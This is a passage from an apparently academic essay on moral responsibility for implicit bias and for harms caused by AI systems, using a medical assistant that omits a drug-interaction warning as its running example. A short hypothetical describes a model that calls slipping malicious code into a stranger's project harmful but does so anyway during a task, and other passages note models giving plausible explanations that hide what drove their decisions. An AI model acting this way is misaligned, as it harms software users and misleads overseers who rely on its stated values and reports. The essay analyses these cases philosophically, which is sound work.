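A broad pattern would meet the behavioral requirement in Brownstein's account but not the emotional one, because he thinks caring about something involves being disposed to have feelings about it. Dropping the emotional requirement and counting any stable priority as a care would imply that a chess program cares about protecting its king.

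Attributionism is still the easiest of the theories discussed so far to extend to models. It does not require an agent to have chosen its priorities, so it would not matter that a model's came from its developer's training, just as it does not matter that Professor P's came from a society she did not choose. But a defender of model responsibility would have to show that the pattern reflects judgments or concern, and is not merely a bad quality of the kind a tire can have.

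### The forgotten birthday

The assistant's fault is a failure to use information, so forgetting may be a closer human comparison than bias. Smith once forgot a close friend's birthday and thinks she was clearly responsible, though she never decided to ignore it. She argues that what occurs to us usually depends on what we think is important.

Benchimol (2012), in *The Significance of Unintentional Omission*, points out that she does not say exactly how forgetting reflects a judgment, and tries to fill the gap. He treats a failure to notice or remember something as evidence of what a person values. A friend of his who works in graphic design notices the fonts on menus, while he notices airplanes overhead, because they care about different things. In another example, Lina promises to water a neighbor's gardenia by nine in the morning, but goes to bed without setting an alarm and oversleeps.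 This suggests that she did not consider the promise very important. But if she had just come home exhausted from visiting a badly injured friend in the hospital, her forgetting would be little evidence of what she values.

Other philosophers who base responsibility on a person's values disagree with Smith about forgetting. *Responsibility for Forgetting* discusses Sripada's example of a woman who forgets to call her grandson on his birthday, even though someone mentions the date during a card game. Sripada thinks she is not responsible, because forgetting did not express who she is. In a similar case from *Vigilance and Control*, Randy forgets to bring bourbon to his friend Al, who blames him, but no decision, desire or other attitude of Randy's seems to explain the failure.

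Murray and colleagues tested which of these factors matter to people. In one study, 399 participants read about a man, also called Randy, who promises to buy ingredients for a friend's birthday cake and absent-mindedly drives past the store. The researchers varied how much he cared about the cake and how much a phone call had just upset him. His stress accounted for about 15% of the variation in how much participants blamed him, and his caring for about 3%. In another study, with 387 participants, Randy forgot a travel form. Stress accounted for about 36% of the variation in blame, and caring had no clear effect.

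On average, participants held Randy at least somewhat responsible even when he cared and was under severe stress. The researchers see this as support for theories on which responsibility depends on a person's abilities, since stress makes it harder to remember things. An attributionist could reply that stress shows what else a person cares about, such as keeping his job. The researchers respond that, if so, Randy's caring about the errand should have mattered more than it did. The results concern ordinary judgments, which could be wrong.

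The assistant's omission resembles forgetting if a direct question about ibuprofen and warfarin would prompt the warning. But people who forget something usually do not have it in mind at the time, whereas the probe detected the danger while the assistant was processing the man's question. The assistant may be more like a doctor who registers the word "warfarin" but is so absorbed in treating the knee that she never thinks about what it means for the prescription.

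Benchimol's idea is difficult to apply to the assistant because an omission is evidence of priorities only when other explanations are unlikely. The small model in the logic study answered YES to every problem because of a badly placed threshold, so its answers were not evidence of what it valued. The assistant told the man to take his tablets with food and did not mention serious bleeding. The same omission by a doctor would suggest strange priorities, but the assistant might have made it only because advice about food appears more often than warnings about bleeding in texts about ibuprofen.

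People can also take steps against their own forgetfulness. *Mnemonic agency?* notes that they can compare a memory with others and ask themselves whether they have forgotten something relevant. A doctor who never does this before prescribing may be to blame even if she cares deeply about her patients. The assistant could similarly check its draft.

### When avowal and conduct differ

Suppose a model says, when asked, that slipping malicious code into a stranger's software project would be harmful. Later, while working on a task that such an attack would help it complete, it carries out the attack anyway.

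If the model has a self in the attributionists' sense, attributionists would disagree about which response expresses it. Arpaly would give more weight to the attack, just as she gives more weight to Huck's help than to his belief that helping is wrong. Smith would also deny that the model's stated view settles what it treats as a reason. On Brownstein's mosaic picture, both responses could express the model's self. Levy would ask which response fits better with the rest of what the model says and does.

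It is also possible that neither response expresses a self. The model may have learned to discuss ethics in one kind of conversation and to complete tasks in another, with little connection between them. People are inconsistent too, but they can notice a conflict between their words and actions and try to resolve it. Someone who says honesty matters and is then caught lying may feel ashamed and change.

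A developer could look for something similar in the medical assistant. Suppose the assistant says that patient safety comes first but often omits warnings that users do not want to hear. The developer could show it a record of these omissions, then ask it new questions about medicines in the same conversation. If it began to include the warnings, its stated concern for safety would have some influence on its conduct, though it might just be following a hint about what the developer wanted. If it apologized but kept omitting them, a patient would have little reason to rely on what it said about its values.

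## Studies of how people assign blame and respond to it

Philosophers disagree about whether Professor P deserves blame. Psychologists have studied whether ordinary people would blame someone like her, and how she might react if they did. Holroyd and colleagues note that many philosophical theories of responsibility are meant to spell out the concept that people already use. If people's judgments conflict with such a theory, its defenders need to explain why.

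### Three versions of John

In *Do Theories of Implicit Race Bias Change Moral Judgments?*, Cameron, Payne and Knobe (2010) gave 92 students at the University of North Carolina a short story about someone who treats African Americans unfairly. Some read about John, who decides on promotions at a company, and others about Jane, who chooses tenants, or Jim, who grades essay exams much as Professor P does.

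The story came in three versions. In the first, John believes in equality but has a subconscious dislike of African Americans, which he does not know about and would reject if he did. In the second, he knows that he sometimes has a gut feeling of dislike, which he rejects but has difficulty controlling. In the third, John says he believes in equality but sometimes unfairly denies African Americans promotions, and the story does not explain why.

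The students rated four statements from 1 to 5, such as "John should be punished for treating African Americans unfairly." They held John least responsible when he did not know about his dislike. When he knew about it and struggled to control it, they judged him about as harshly as when the story gave no explanation. The version they read accounted for 13% of the variation in their ratings. A second experiment with another 92 students produced the same pattern, with the version accounting for 19%.

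So the students accepted ignorance as a partial excuse, as Saul and Levy do, but did not excuse John much for finding his bias hard to control. They may not have believed that he found it hard. In the second experiment, they rated how far John could control his bias. The average was 3.77 when the story said that he found this hard and 3.74 when it didn't mention difficulty, compared with 3.03 when he was unaware. The results therefore do not show that people would blame someone who they agreed had no control.

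The students also rated whether John's behavior reflected the person he truly was. These ratings hardly differed between the versions (3.13 when he was unaware, 3.23 when he knew and 3.07 without an explanation), although the students blamed John less when he was unaware. This fits the distinction between attributability and blameworthiness.

It is less clear why they blamed him less. Students who read about the unaware John felt less anger and thought he had less control, and either could have led them to excuse him. But they may instead have decided how much to blame him first and then adjusted their other answers to match. The data fit both explanations, and Cameron and colleagues decline to choose between them.

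The students did not learn from any of the stories whether John could have found out about his dislike, which is what matters most to Washington and Kelly. The students might not have excused John in a fourth version where he had skipped a training course on bias.

### Implicit and explicit discrimination

Natalie Daumeyer and her colleagues compared reactions to implicit and explicit bias in *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias* (2019). According to a 2020 summary by the SECDEI Journal Club, a reading group for physicists, 273 and 299 participants in the first two experiments read an article about doctors who treated patients differently because of politically charged habits such as using marijuana. In one version, the doctors were somewhat aware of the difference in treatment and thought that being tough would help the patients. In the other, they were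 not conscious of it.

Both groups of participants held the unaware doctors less accountable, by which the researchers meant less blameworthy. Only the second group was less willing to punish them and less concerned about the bias.

A third experiment, about bias against older patients, varied the harm. Some participants read that the patients were less satisfied with their visits, and others that the patients died earlier. Participants held doctors who were unaware of their bias less accountable in both cases, and were also less supportive of efforts to reduce the bias. The researchers worry that publicity about implicit bias may make people more tolerant of discrimination.

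The excuse also appeared in a final experiment about police officers and race, but participants with a strong personal commitment to avoiding prejudice held the officers more accountable than others did.

These experiments do not isolate awareness as well as the stories about John do. The aware doctors had also decided that the different treatment was justified, whereas John rejected his dislike in both versions that explained it. Participants may have been responding to the doctors' decision as well as their awareness.

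Daumeyer, Onyeador and Richeson (2020) repeated the comparison for gender discrimination in four studies. Women held male perpetrators more accountable than men did, but both groups were more lenient when the bias was implicit. This is some evidence against Luc Faucher's suggestion that people who suffer discrimination judge it without regard to conscious intention. But the participants read about discrimination against someone else, and might judge differently if it had happened to them.

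### What happens when someone is blamed

Many companies that train their staff about implicit bias take care not to blame anyone. Facebook's course, for example, presents a biased IAT score as a product of a person's surroundings, not a comment on who she is. The worry, which Saul and Vargas have both raised, is that blame makes people hostile. Holroyd and colleagues report that Zheng cites a 2011 study by Lisa Legault and others in which confrontational messages produced defensiveness and more bias.

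In *To Blame?* (2020), Scaife, Stafford and colleagues, including Holroyd, tested this worry on students at the University of Sheffield. Students first played a shooting game like the one Brownstein discusses. An experimenter then pretended to analyze their results and told those in the blame group, from a script, that their choices revealed negative attitudes toward black people, that they were "blameworthy for having these discriminatory attitudes and behaviours", and that it would be normal to feel guilty. Everyone in this group heard the same script, however they had played, and learned the truth afterwards.

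In one experiment, the researchers compared this script with one that told students they were entirely blameless. The two groups, totaling 116 students, had almost the same scores on a race IAT afterwards (0.18 with blame and 0.24 without, where 0 means no preference). But the reassurance had not worked, since 49 of the 56 students who were told they were blameless still felt guilty and 23 felt blamed.

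The main experiment therefore used a different comparison. Some of its 162 students heard the blaming script, and the others were told only that their data had been saved and would mean nothing until all the results were in. The average IAT score was 0.29 in the blame group and 0.39 in the control group. The difference, 0.18 standard deviations, could be due to chance, but the results rule out more than a small increase in bias from blame.

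Blame had a much clearer effect on what the students said they would do. The blamed students rated their intention to change their behavior because of the experiment at 5.03 on average, compared with 3.48 for the others. This difference of 0.85 standard deviations is large for a psychology experiment. The blamed students were also more anxious, by 0.41 standard deviations.

It is hard to attribute the stronger intentions to blame itself, because the control group had learned nothing about their own bias and so had little reason to change. A calm report of a biased result, without blame, might have worked just as well, and Scaife and colleagues say that researchers still need to test this. They planned only the comparison of IAT scores in advance, and they acknowledge that students may have stated good intentions because these were socially expected.

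Six months after the first of these two experiments, 60 of its students came back. Their average IAT score was 0.42, close to the 0.48 of an earlier group who had received no feedback. But 68% said they had done something since the experiment to make sure they treated people equally, and over 90% were glad they had taken part. Holroyd and colleagues had cited this follow-up as a sign that blame has a lasting effect on intentions. This evidence is weak because 24 of the 60 had heard that they were blameless, there was no control group, and students who resented the experiment may have stayed away.

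The Sheffield results do not contradict Legault's. Her study put outside pressure on people to avoid prejudice, while the Sheffield script, delivered calmly and in private, appealed to a standard that nearly all the students already accepted. Someone who does not share the standard, or whose employer makes her attend, might react with more hostility. If a colleague wants Professor P to change her marking, the experiment suggests he need not avoid criticizing her, though it does not show that criticism would lead her to cover the names on the essays.

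### Who people blame when a machine causes harm

Researchers studied how people blame machines well before language models were in common use, and the machines in those older studies were much simpler than a medical assistant that can discuss its own answers. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two studies that used real cases from COMPAS, the program that scored Brisha Borden and Vernon Prater. In one, 200 Americans judged advice to a court about whether to release defendants on bail. In the other, 194 Americans imagined a court in which the program made some of these decisions itself. Each person read eight cases, four involving the program and four a human judge, and learned whether the defendant later committed another crime.

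The participants then said how far they agreed with statements about several kinds of responsibility. They blamed the program and the judge to a similar degree, but agreed less with blaming either than with almost any other statement. They were just as reluctant to say that either should compensate anyone. For both, they agreed most that the adviser or decision-maker should justify itself. They agreed with this slightly more for human advisers than for the program as an adviser, but equally for the judge and the program as decision-makers. They saw the judge as having more authority, more of the necessary skill and a stronger duty to protect people.

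Lima and colleagues conclude that people want AI systems that can explain their decisions. But as the hiring studies showed, a language model can give a plausible explanation that leaves out what influenced its decision.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, studied a far more serious harm. Their 307 participants in the United States, Japan and Germany read about a general who sends an aircraft to attack a factory, but the pilot instead bombs surrendering soldiers. Half the participants read that the pilot was an experienced man called Woods, and the rest that it was EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own decisions".

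Participants considered the bombing equally wrong in both cases. They held Woods more morally responsible than EMEX2, by 0.62 standard deviations in the United States, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany. Still, EMEX2's average responsibility rating was above the middle of the seven-point scale in the United States and Germany, and close to the middle in Japan.

People held the general more responsible when he had sent the machine, EMEX2, than when he had sent a human pilot, by 0.58 to 0.73 standard deviations depending on the country. The average rating for pilot and general together stayed about the same, as if people had a fixed amount of responsibility to assign and moved some of it from the pilot to the general. They still considered the general who sent EMEX2 less responsible than a human pilot. Kneer and Christen fear that people who use such systems irresponsibly could exploit this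 by blaming the machine.

The developer of the medical assistant is in a position similar to the general's, but it also built the system. The story about EMEX2 never mentions a manufacturer, so it does not show how people would divide responsibility between a machine's manufacturer and its user.

### Less anger at biased algorithms

In studies of discrimination, people have been more forgiving of machines than of people. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a 2024 review, people feel less moral outrage when an algorithm discriminates than when a person does, and are less inclined to blame the organization behind it. The review suggests that people may see algorithms as having no prejudiced motive. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (2025) describes a similar result for hiring, where sexist decisions caused less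 anger when made by an AI system than when made by human recruiters.

*For Me or Against Me?* (2024) reports that participants found an unfavorable decision fairer, and reacted less negatively, if AI had made it. They did not necessarily think the decision was discriminatory. But someone who assumes a machine is fair is less likely to check whether its decision was fair.

The same review describes research on service robots in which customers who lost out because of a robot's mistake held the robot less responsible than a human worker, and held the company more responsible. When a model discriminates, however, the company also seems to receive less blame. An employer that replaces a biased recruiter with an equally biased model might therefore face fewer complaints, although the applicants would be no better off.

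### What people's judgments can settle

Based on these studies, if Professor P tells her department that her bias was unconscious, her colleagues will probably blame her less, and may also feel less need to change how the department marks essays. The studies don't show whether she deserves less blame, because the participants could have been too lenient with John, or too harsh on the version of him who was trying to control his dislike.

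Their judgments about machines are open to the same doubt. Kneer and Christen say philosophers broadly agree that such systems are not proper targets of moral blame. They suggest that participants may have believed EMEX2 had malicious intentions or was reckless. If so, the ratings of EMEX2 reflect what people believe about machines, and would probably fall if those beliefs changed.

Evidence that blame reduces bias would not establish who deserves blame. Holroyd and colleagues say that if blame does reduce bias, there may be a reason to blame people who do not deserve it, but that doing so would need a much stronger justification. Scaife and colleagues also separate the effects of blame from the question of whether people deserve it.

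None of the machine studies described here involved a system that encoded a fact and failed to report it. Researchers could test this case by giving people different versions of the story about warfarin and ibuprofen. In one, the assistant has no information about the danger. In another, a probe detects the information in the assistant's hidden states, but nobody has looked at the probe's output. In a third, the developer's staff see the output and do nothing. Participants would rate how much blame the assistant and the developer each deserve, and a matching set of stories could replace the assistant with a forgetful doctor.

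If people blamed the assistant more in the second version than in the first, they would be treating the probe reading as a sign that the assistant knew better. The researchers would then need to explain to some participants that a probe can find information a model never uses, and see whether the extra blame disappeared.

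## Answering without blame, and who would answer for a model

A student with an unfairly low mark may care more about getting his essay reread than about whether Professor P deserves blame. Some philosophers of implicit bias start with what she owes him and treat blame as a separate question. Their approach might suit language models because it does not depend on whether a model can deserve blame. Someone still has to correct the mistake, though, and it is less obvious who that is when a model made it.

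### Repair without fault

In *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, Zheng traces attributability and remedial responsibility to two different problems. Attributability comes from the philosophy of action, which asks what makes something a person's own act and not just an event that happens to her. Remedial responsibility comes from political philosophy, which asks how a community should share out duties and burdens. Somebody has to bear the burdens of a harm, and if nobody else takes them on, they stay with the victim. Zheng thinks a community can fairly assign them to a person because of her role, or because she was causally close to the harm, even if she was not at fault. In Zheng's view, a bias is not attributable to someone who would reject it and has made reasonable efforts against it. A teacher in that position would still owe her students a second reading of their work.

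Zheng prefers this kind of responsibility for two practical reasons. Bias is hard to prove for any one mark, and people often respond to blame with denial. The Sheffield experiments on blame weaken the second reason, but the first is stronger. A department can have a whole set of essays reread without proving which marks were unfair.

People can also criticize Professor P without blaming her. Zheng's *Responding to Bias* contrasts "summative" responses such as blame, which judge that someone fell below a moral minimum, with "formative" ones, which start from the fact that everyone's moral agency is limited. Teachers make a similar distinction between a final grade and comments on a draft.

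Fricker (2016), in *Fault and No-fault Responsibility for Implicit Prejudice*, defends responsibility without fault by appealing to an emotion the philosopher Bernard Williams called agent-regret. Williams described a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that a bystander would not, because he was the one who did it. Fricker imagines a woman who assesses job applicants' writing samples. Prejudice leads her to rank some of them too low, and she has no way of knowing this. Fricker compares her to Oedipus, who chose to fight a man and marry a woman but could not have known they were his parents.

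Fricker thinks the assessor is responsible for the ranking, although not to blame for it, and is therefore obliged to act. The assessor should withdraw the ranking, have other people reassess the samples without names, and press her employer to remove names in future.

### Procedures or training

The assessor probably cannot change the hiring procedure alone. Fricker argues that once the assessor tells the appointing committee about the problem, the committee also acquires a duty to act, and should design its procedures so that bias has fewer chances to affect them. Fricker is much more cautious about employers offering their staff de-biasing exercises, because no set of exercises yet works reliably across settings and kinds of people, and a failed program could cause resentment. Lai's studies of short interventions support her caution.

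Zheng is also wary of trying to fix individuals, and describes experiments that suggest why. In one, white women showed more implicit racial bias when they expected to evaluate a black partner's work than when they expected a black partner to evaluate theirs. Professor P is in the evaluating role whenever she marks. In another, researchers falsely told some students that they were getting better at responding positively to black people. These students then sat further from a black partner and showed more implicit bias than students told they were not improving. A training course that ends by congratulating people could have the same effect.

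A change in people's surroundings sometimes reduces implicit bias without any training. Zheng cites a study of white students whose university had randomly assigned them a black or a white roommate. Those with black roommates were less satisfied with their roommates than the others were, but their implicit bias fell over their first term.

In a comment on Zheng's post, Alex Madva objected that any success can make people complacent, including successful institutional reform. A department that has just introduced anonymous marking may also decide that its work is done. That seems right, but anonymous marking still hides names once everyone is complacent, while a trained professor has to keep making an effort.

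Anonymous procedures also have faults. Fricker notes that hiding an applicant's age can also hide that she is new to the profession, which might be a good reason to forgive some immaturity in her writing. If members of a disadvantaged group are more often early in their careers, anonymity could hurt the people it was meant to help.

The philosopher Sally Haslanger doubts that implicit bias deserves so much attention. In an example that Zheng retells, only the wife in a couple can get parental leave, so the couple sensibly decides that she will be the main caregiver, and her income falls behind her husband's. Nobody needs to be biased for this to happen. Zheng agrees that the injustice lies in the structure, but replies that structures change only when particular people work to change them. A theory of responsibility has to explain why any particular person should do that work. By this reasoning,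 Professor P ought to help reform how her department marks, even if her own bias explains only part of the gap in marks.

### Blame as a way of making people better

Holroyd explains in *Two Ways of Socializing Moral Responsibility* that Manuel Vargas defends our practices of praise and blame because, taken as a whole and in the long run, they help people recognize moral considerations and act on them. An older theory, which Holroyd finds coldly manipulative, held that a person is blameworthy if blaming her would have good effects. Vargas avoids part of the problem by judging the whole system of norms by its effects, not each act of blame.

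Vargas also thinks that people's ability to respond to reasons depends heavily on their situation. One of his examples is stereotype threat, in which a person who is reminded of a stereotype about her own group performs worse because of the stress. A person can therefore be a responsible agent in one setting and not in another. How sensitive to reasons she must be to count as responsible depends on which standard would best help people in the actual world become more sensitive to them.

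Suppose Professor P marks alone, with the names visible, in a department that never compares marks. Vargas would ask whether holding professors responsible in such conditions helps them to become fairer. If it does not, because the conditions block their sensitivity too thoroughly, he would deny that she is a responsible agent in that setting, rather than call her a responsible agent with a good excuse. The sensible response would then be to improve the setting, which is why he writes about a moral ecology. Vargas (2017) sees reasons both for and against blaming people for what their biases lead them to do, and suggests that implicit bias may show that the usual picture of agency is mistaken.

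Victoria McGeer shares Vargas's aim but reaches a stricter verdict. She counts people as responsive to reasons if others can make them sensitive to those reasons, much as an immune system can learn to fight a disease it has not met before. Holroyd defends a version of this view. Professor P would be responsible on this view if her students or colleagues could get her to see the problem. Holroyd points out that McGeer leaves it unclear whether these others include only the people someone is likely to face, or also critics that person could merely imagine. This matters for Professor P because her colleagues mark much as she does.

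### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is responsible. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. His argument, as Vallor and Vierkant present it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A learning system adapts to its surroundings, so its designers and operators cannot fully predict what it will do, even when it is working normally.
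2. It is wrong to hold people morally responsible for harm that they could not have foreseen or prevented.
3. The machine does not meet even the most basic conditions for moral responsibility.
4. Therefore nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm that such systems cause.

Older machines such as mechanical looms did not raise this problem, because someone could usually have predicted what they would do. One reply is that whoever chose to use an unpredictable machine is responsible for that choice. Those who argue that the gap exists answer that an unpredictable system can still be safer overall than the alternatives, so never using one would give up real benefits.

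The medical assistant does not fit the second premise well. Its developer could have predicted that it would sometimes leave out drug warnings, and could have tested for that, even though nobody could have predicted that this man would ask about ibuprofen on that day.

Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap, and implicit bias is part of his case. People often cannot give adequate reasons for their decisions because of such biases, yet we still demand answers from them. We also hold people accountable for unpredictable creatures that are not responsible for themselves, such as dogs that bite. Tigard thinks we can treat AI systems similarly, by demanding that they do better in future.

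Vallor and Vierkant agree with much of this but think Tigard has left out a step, since demanding answers from people does not show that we are entitled to them. Vargas, whom Tigard cites, regards our inability to give our real reasons as a problem that a theory of responsibility must solve.

### Vulnerability to other people's reactions

Vallor and Vierkant begin by arguing that limited knowledge and control are not unique to AI. They cite experiments in which hunger, fatigue and barely noticed images seemed to affect people's choices, though they acknowledge that researchers dispute how well such findings replicate. People also invent reasons for what they did, and language models do something similar when asked about their mistakes. If such limits removed responsibility, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

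Vallor and Vierkant then borrow from Vargas and McGeer to explain why holding people responsible still makes sense. Being a responsible agent, they suggest, is more like being a good mountain biker than like being lactose intolerant, because it is a skill that people need feedback from others to keep up. The feedback works because people can be hurt by it, a susceptibility that Vallor and Vierkant call vulnerability. If someone whom Professor P has wronged is angry with her, she may feel ashamed and fear losing her colleagues' respect, and so take more care.

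An AI system is not vulnerable to the anger of someone it harms. The software feels no shame, and the people involved with it are usually too many and too far from the victim for that anger to reach the right person. Vallor and Vierkant call this the vulnerability gap and illustrate it with a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled.

In the first version, a clinician makes the wrong diagnosis and cannot explain why, even afterwards. She and the patient both know that she has to answer for the mistake. The patient's distress may lead her to check her judgments with a colleague more often.

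In the second version, an AI system makes the diagnosis. A medical professional, working in a team with software engineers and data scientists, occasionally checks samples of its results. The patient does not know whom to ask, and it is not clear that any member of the team has a duty to answer someone they have never met.

Vallor and Vierkant then change the second version so that one doctor invented and built the system and runs it alone. She may understand the mistake no better than the team did, but she plainly has to answer for it. They conclude that a lack of knowledge and control did not create the gap, since the clinician and the inventor lack these too.

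The inventor has more control over the system's design than any member of the team, because she made every decision about it and each of them made only a few. She also has a closer tie to the patient. The example shows that dividing the work among many people makes it harder to find someone who must answer, but it does not separate the effect of losing vulnerability from the effect of dividing control.

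Vulnerability is not enough either. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline employee at a help desk who has to face a stranded passenger while automated systems decide how to rebook him. She can feel his anger, but she did not cause the problem and cannot solve it. If a company sent a sympathetic employee like her to speak to the man with the sore knee, it would not have given him an answer.

How much the vulnerability gap matters also depends on what responsibility is for. Even if Professor P felt no shame, she could still reread the essays, and her dean could still require her to. Zheng's kind of responsibility needs people with the means to repair the harm, whether or not criticism hurts them. Vallor and Vierkant would reply that anger and remorse also build trust between people, and that a corporate fine does not replace them. They admit they do not yet have a solution. They consider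 forward-looking efforts to improve a company's character, but these might still leave its staff able to offer a victim only an apology.

### Whether a model could bear some of the responsibility

In a 2021 paper, Dane Leigh Gogoshin proposed that an AI system would be a responsible agent, and a member of the moral community, if it could reliably behave according to moral norms, even if it felt nothing. Engineers could correct it without making it feel guilty. Vallor and Vierkant answer that holding people responsible is meant to develop agents who understand moral reasons, and not only to improve behavior. Engineers might be able to steer an asteroid away from Earth, but that would not make the asteroid responsible for its path. When engineers train a model to give better warnings, they are the ones who understand why patients need them.

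The missing warning raises another difficulty for this proposal. If a system must behave reliably to be responsible, an assistant that often leaves out warnings is not responsible for leaving them out. The test would apply best to an assistant that rarely fails, the kind patients have least reason to complain about.

Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, assumes that AI systems cannot deserve blame in the "basic" sense, in which an agent deserves blame simply for having knowingly done wrong, not because blaming it would do some good. She accepts that responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they are much of a loss, because she thinks our practices of blame are flawed and often harmful. In her view, the people behind AI and their aims matter more morally than how opaque the systems are.

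Ma and Valton hold that those who design AI systems or put them into use are generally responsible for what the systems believe today. But they speculate that future systems might bear more responsibility for their beliefs than people do. People commonly excuse a bad belief by saying that they cannot choose what to believe, or that their time, memory and reasoning are limited. A future system might be able to delete a stored belief at will, and it would have far more memory and speed than people do.

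Removing an excuse matters only for something that could be responsible. A calculator never gets tired, but this does not make it more to blame for a wrong result. Ma and Valton allow for this by making responsibility depend on the kind of agency a system has. The medical example also suggests that memory and deletion are the wrong abilities to look for, since the assistant's fault was failing to use information it already had.

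### Who must answer for the missing warning

According to Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, the trouble with AI is that too many people are responsible, not too few. He argues that a person is "strictly" answerable for a harm, whether or not she was at fault, if she meets two conditions:

1. She caused the harm or contributed to it.
2. She had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

Williams's truck driver meets both. The child's parents may ask him what happened and whether he was careful, and he owes them a reply, which might be short and include an apology. Kiener builds on an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If a father has good reason to take his children to the beach today and does not manage it, he still has that reason, so he should take them tomorrow or make it up to them in some other way. Likewise, the driver had an obligation to prevent accidents, and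 now that one has happened, he should do the next best thing. Walking away as if the accident had nothing to do with him would insult the family.

Kiener presents this as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. David Shoemaker disagrees about the driver, because the accident did not reflect any of the driver's judgments.

Kiener also rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with each person's share shrinking as more people are involved. In his example, Carol writes software that speeds a car up when its sensors detect clear conditions, and Dan fits tires that grip poorly on wet roads. A brief gap in the fog leads to a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener thinks both must answer for the whole crash, though one may have a stronger obligation to do so. Participants in Kneer and Christen's study, however, seemed to reason as if blaming the general more meant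 blaming the pilot less.

A victim cannot demand answers from every engineer, tester and executive, but picking out a few would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can volunteer to be held answerable, which makes it fair for the victim to demand answers from that person.

In the medical example, suppose a pharmacy chain, the deployer, pays the developer for the assistant and offers it to customers through an app. Both companies contributed to what happened, and both had an obligation to guard against dangerous advice. The assistant told the man how much ibuprofen to take, and that advice would be among the causes if he started to bleed. This matters because Kiener sets aside the problem of responsibility for omissions, which might seem to exclude a missing warning. The first condition is harder to apply to an employee who should have run a safety test and did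 not, because her only contribution was an omission.

The assistant, the developer and the pharmacy chain could each provide different things:

| What the man might want | Assistant | Developer | Pharmacy chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explanation | It can write one, but this may not match the real cause | It can run tests on the hidden states to look for the cause | It can explain why it chose the assistant and how it checked it |
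| A correction | It can give one if he writes again | It may not know who he is | A pharmacist can phone him |
| A warning to other users | It can warn only the people who talk to it | It can alert every company that uses the assistant | It can alert its own customers |
| A search for similar omissions | It can reread any conversations that someone gives it | It can test other pairs of drugs | It can look for other customers on warfarin who asked about painkillers |

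The correction is the most urgent because the man may still be taking both drugs. A pharmacist can phone him before anyone knows why the warning was missing. The explanation can wait, and may never be found. Vallor and Vierkant follow the philosopher Antony Duff in holding that people can owe an apology, a remedy or a reform even when they have no explanation. The search for similar errors matters because a developer that fixed only this pair of drugs would leave other patients at risk. Professor P's department would face the same problem if it reread one essay but didn't review the three years of marks.

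The assistant helped cause the harm, so it meets part of the first condition. But Kiener's conditions are for people, and the second requires an obligation. His examples of people with such obligations are engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives. He also defines an answerable agent as someone others can intelligibly ask for her justifying reasons. Nobody has shown that the assistant had any such reasons for leaving out the warning.

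The assistant can still provide part of an answer that somebody else owes, as a flight recorder helps investigators explain a crash. Vallor and Vierkant allow that a system's machine parts might give limited answers of this sort. But investigators should trust the assistant less than a flight recorder, because the assistant writes its explanation after the event. They could use the explanation as a lead and check it by changing the hidden states to see whether the warning appears.

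### Rules for a model and commitments by its developer

Developers publish documents that set out how they want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The rules in these documents are norms for the model, and are easily mistaken for responsibilities that the model bears.

Suppose the medical assistant's developer publishes a rule that the assistant should mention serious drug interactions even if the user does not ask. Anyone can then judge that the answer about ibuprofen fell short. A building code likewise lets an inspector judge that a beam is too thin, but this does not make the beam responsible. To be responsible, the assistant would also have to meet the conditions for responsibility, such as understanding why patients should have the warning. The developer cannot give it this understanding by writing that it is responsible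 for its advice.

If the developer adds that it will test for missing warnings before each release and tell patients when it finds one, it makes a commitment of its own that patients and pharmacies can hold it to. Developers also publish system cards, which report a new model's test results. A system card that gave the rate of missing warnings would help the pharmacy chain decide whether to use the assistant, but it would not correct the advice that customers had already received.

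A norm for the model can also increase what the developer has to answer for. Publishing the rule about drug interactions shows that the developer recognized the danger, and it gives patients a reason to expect warnings. The company would then have a harder time arguing that it had no obligation to guard against missing warnings. If it instead announced that the assistant had broken the rules, customers might conclude that the company had identified who was to blame, even if nobody had yet told the man to stop taking ibuprofen.
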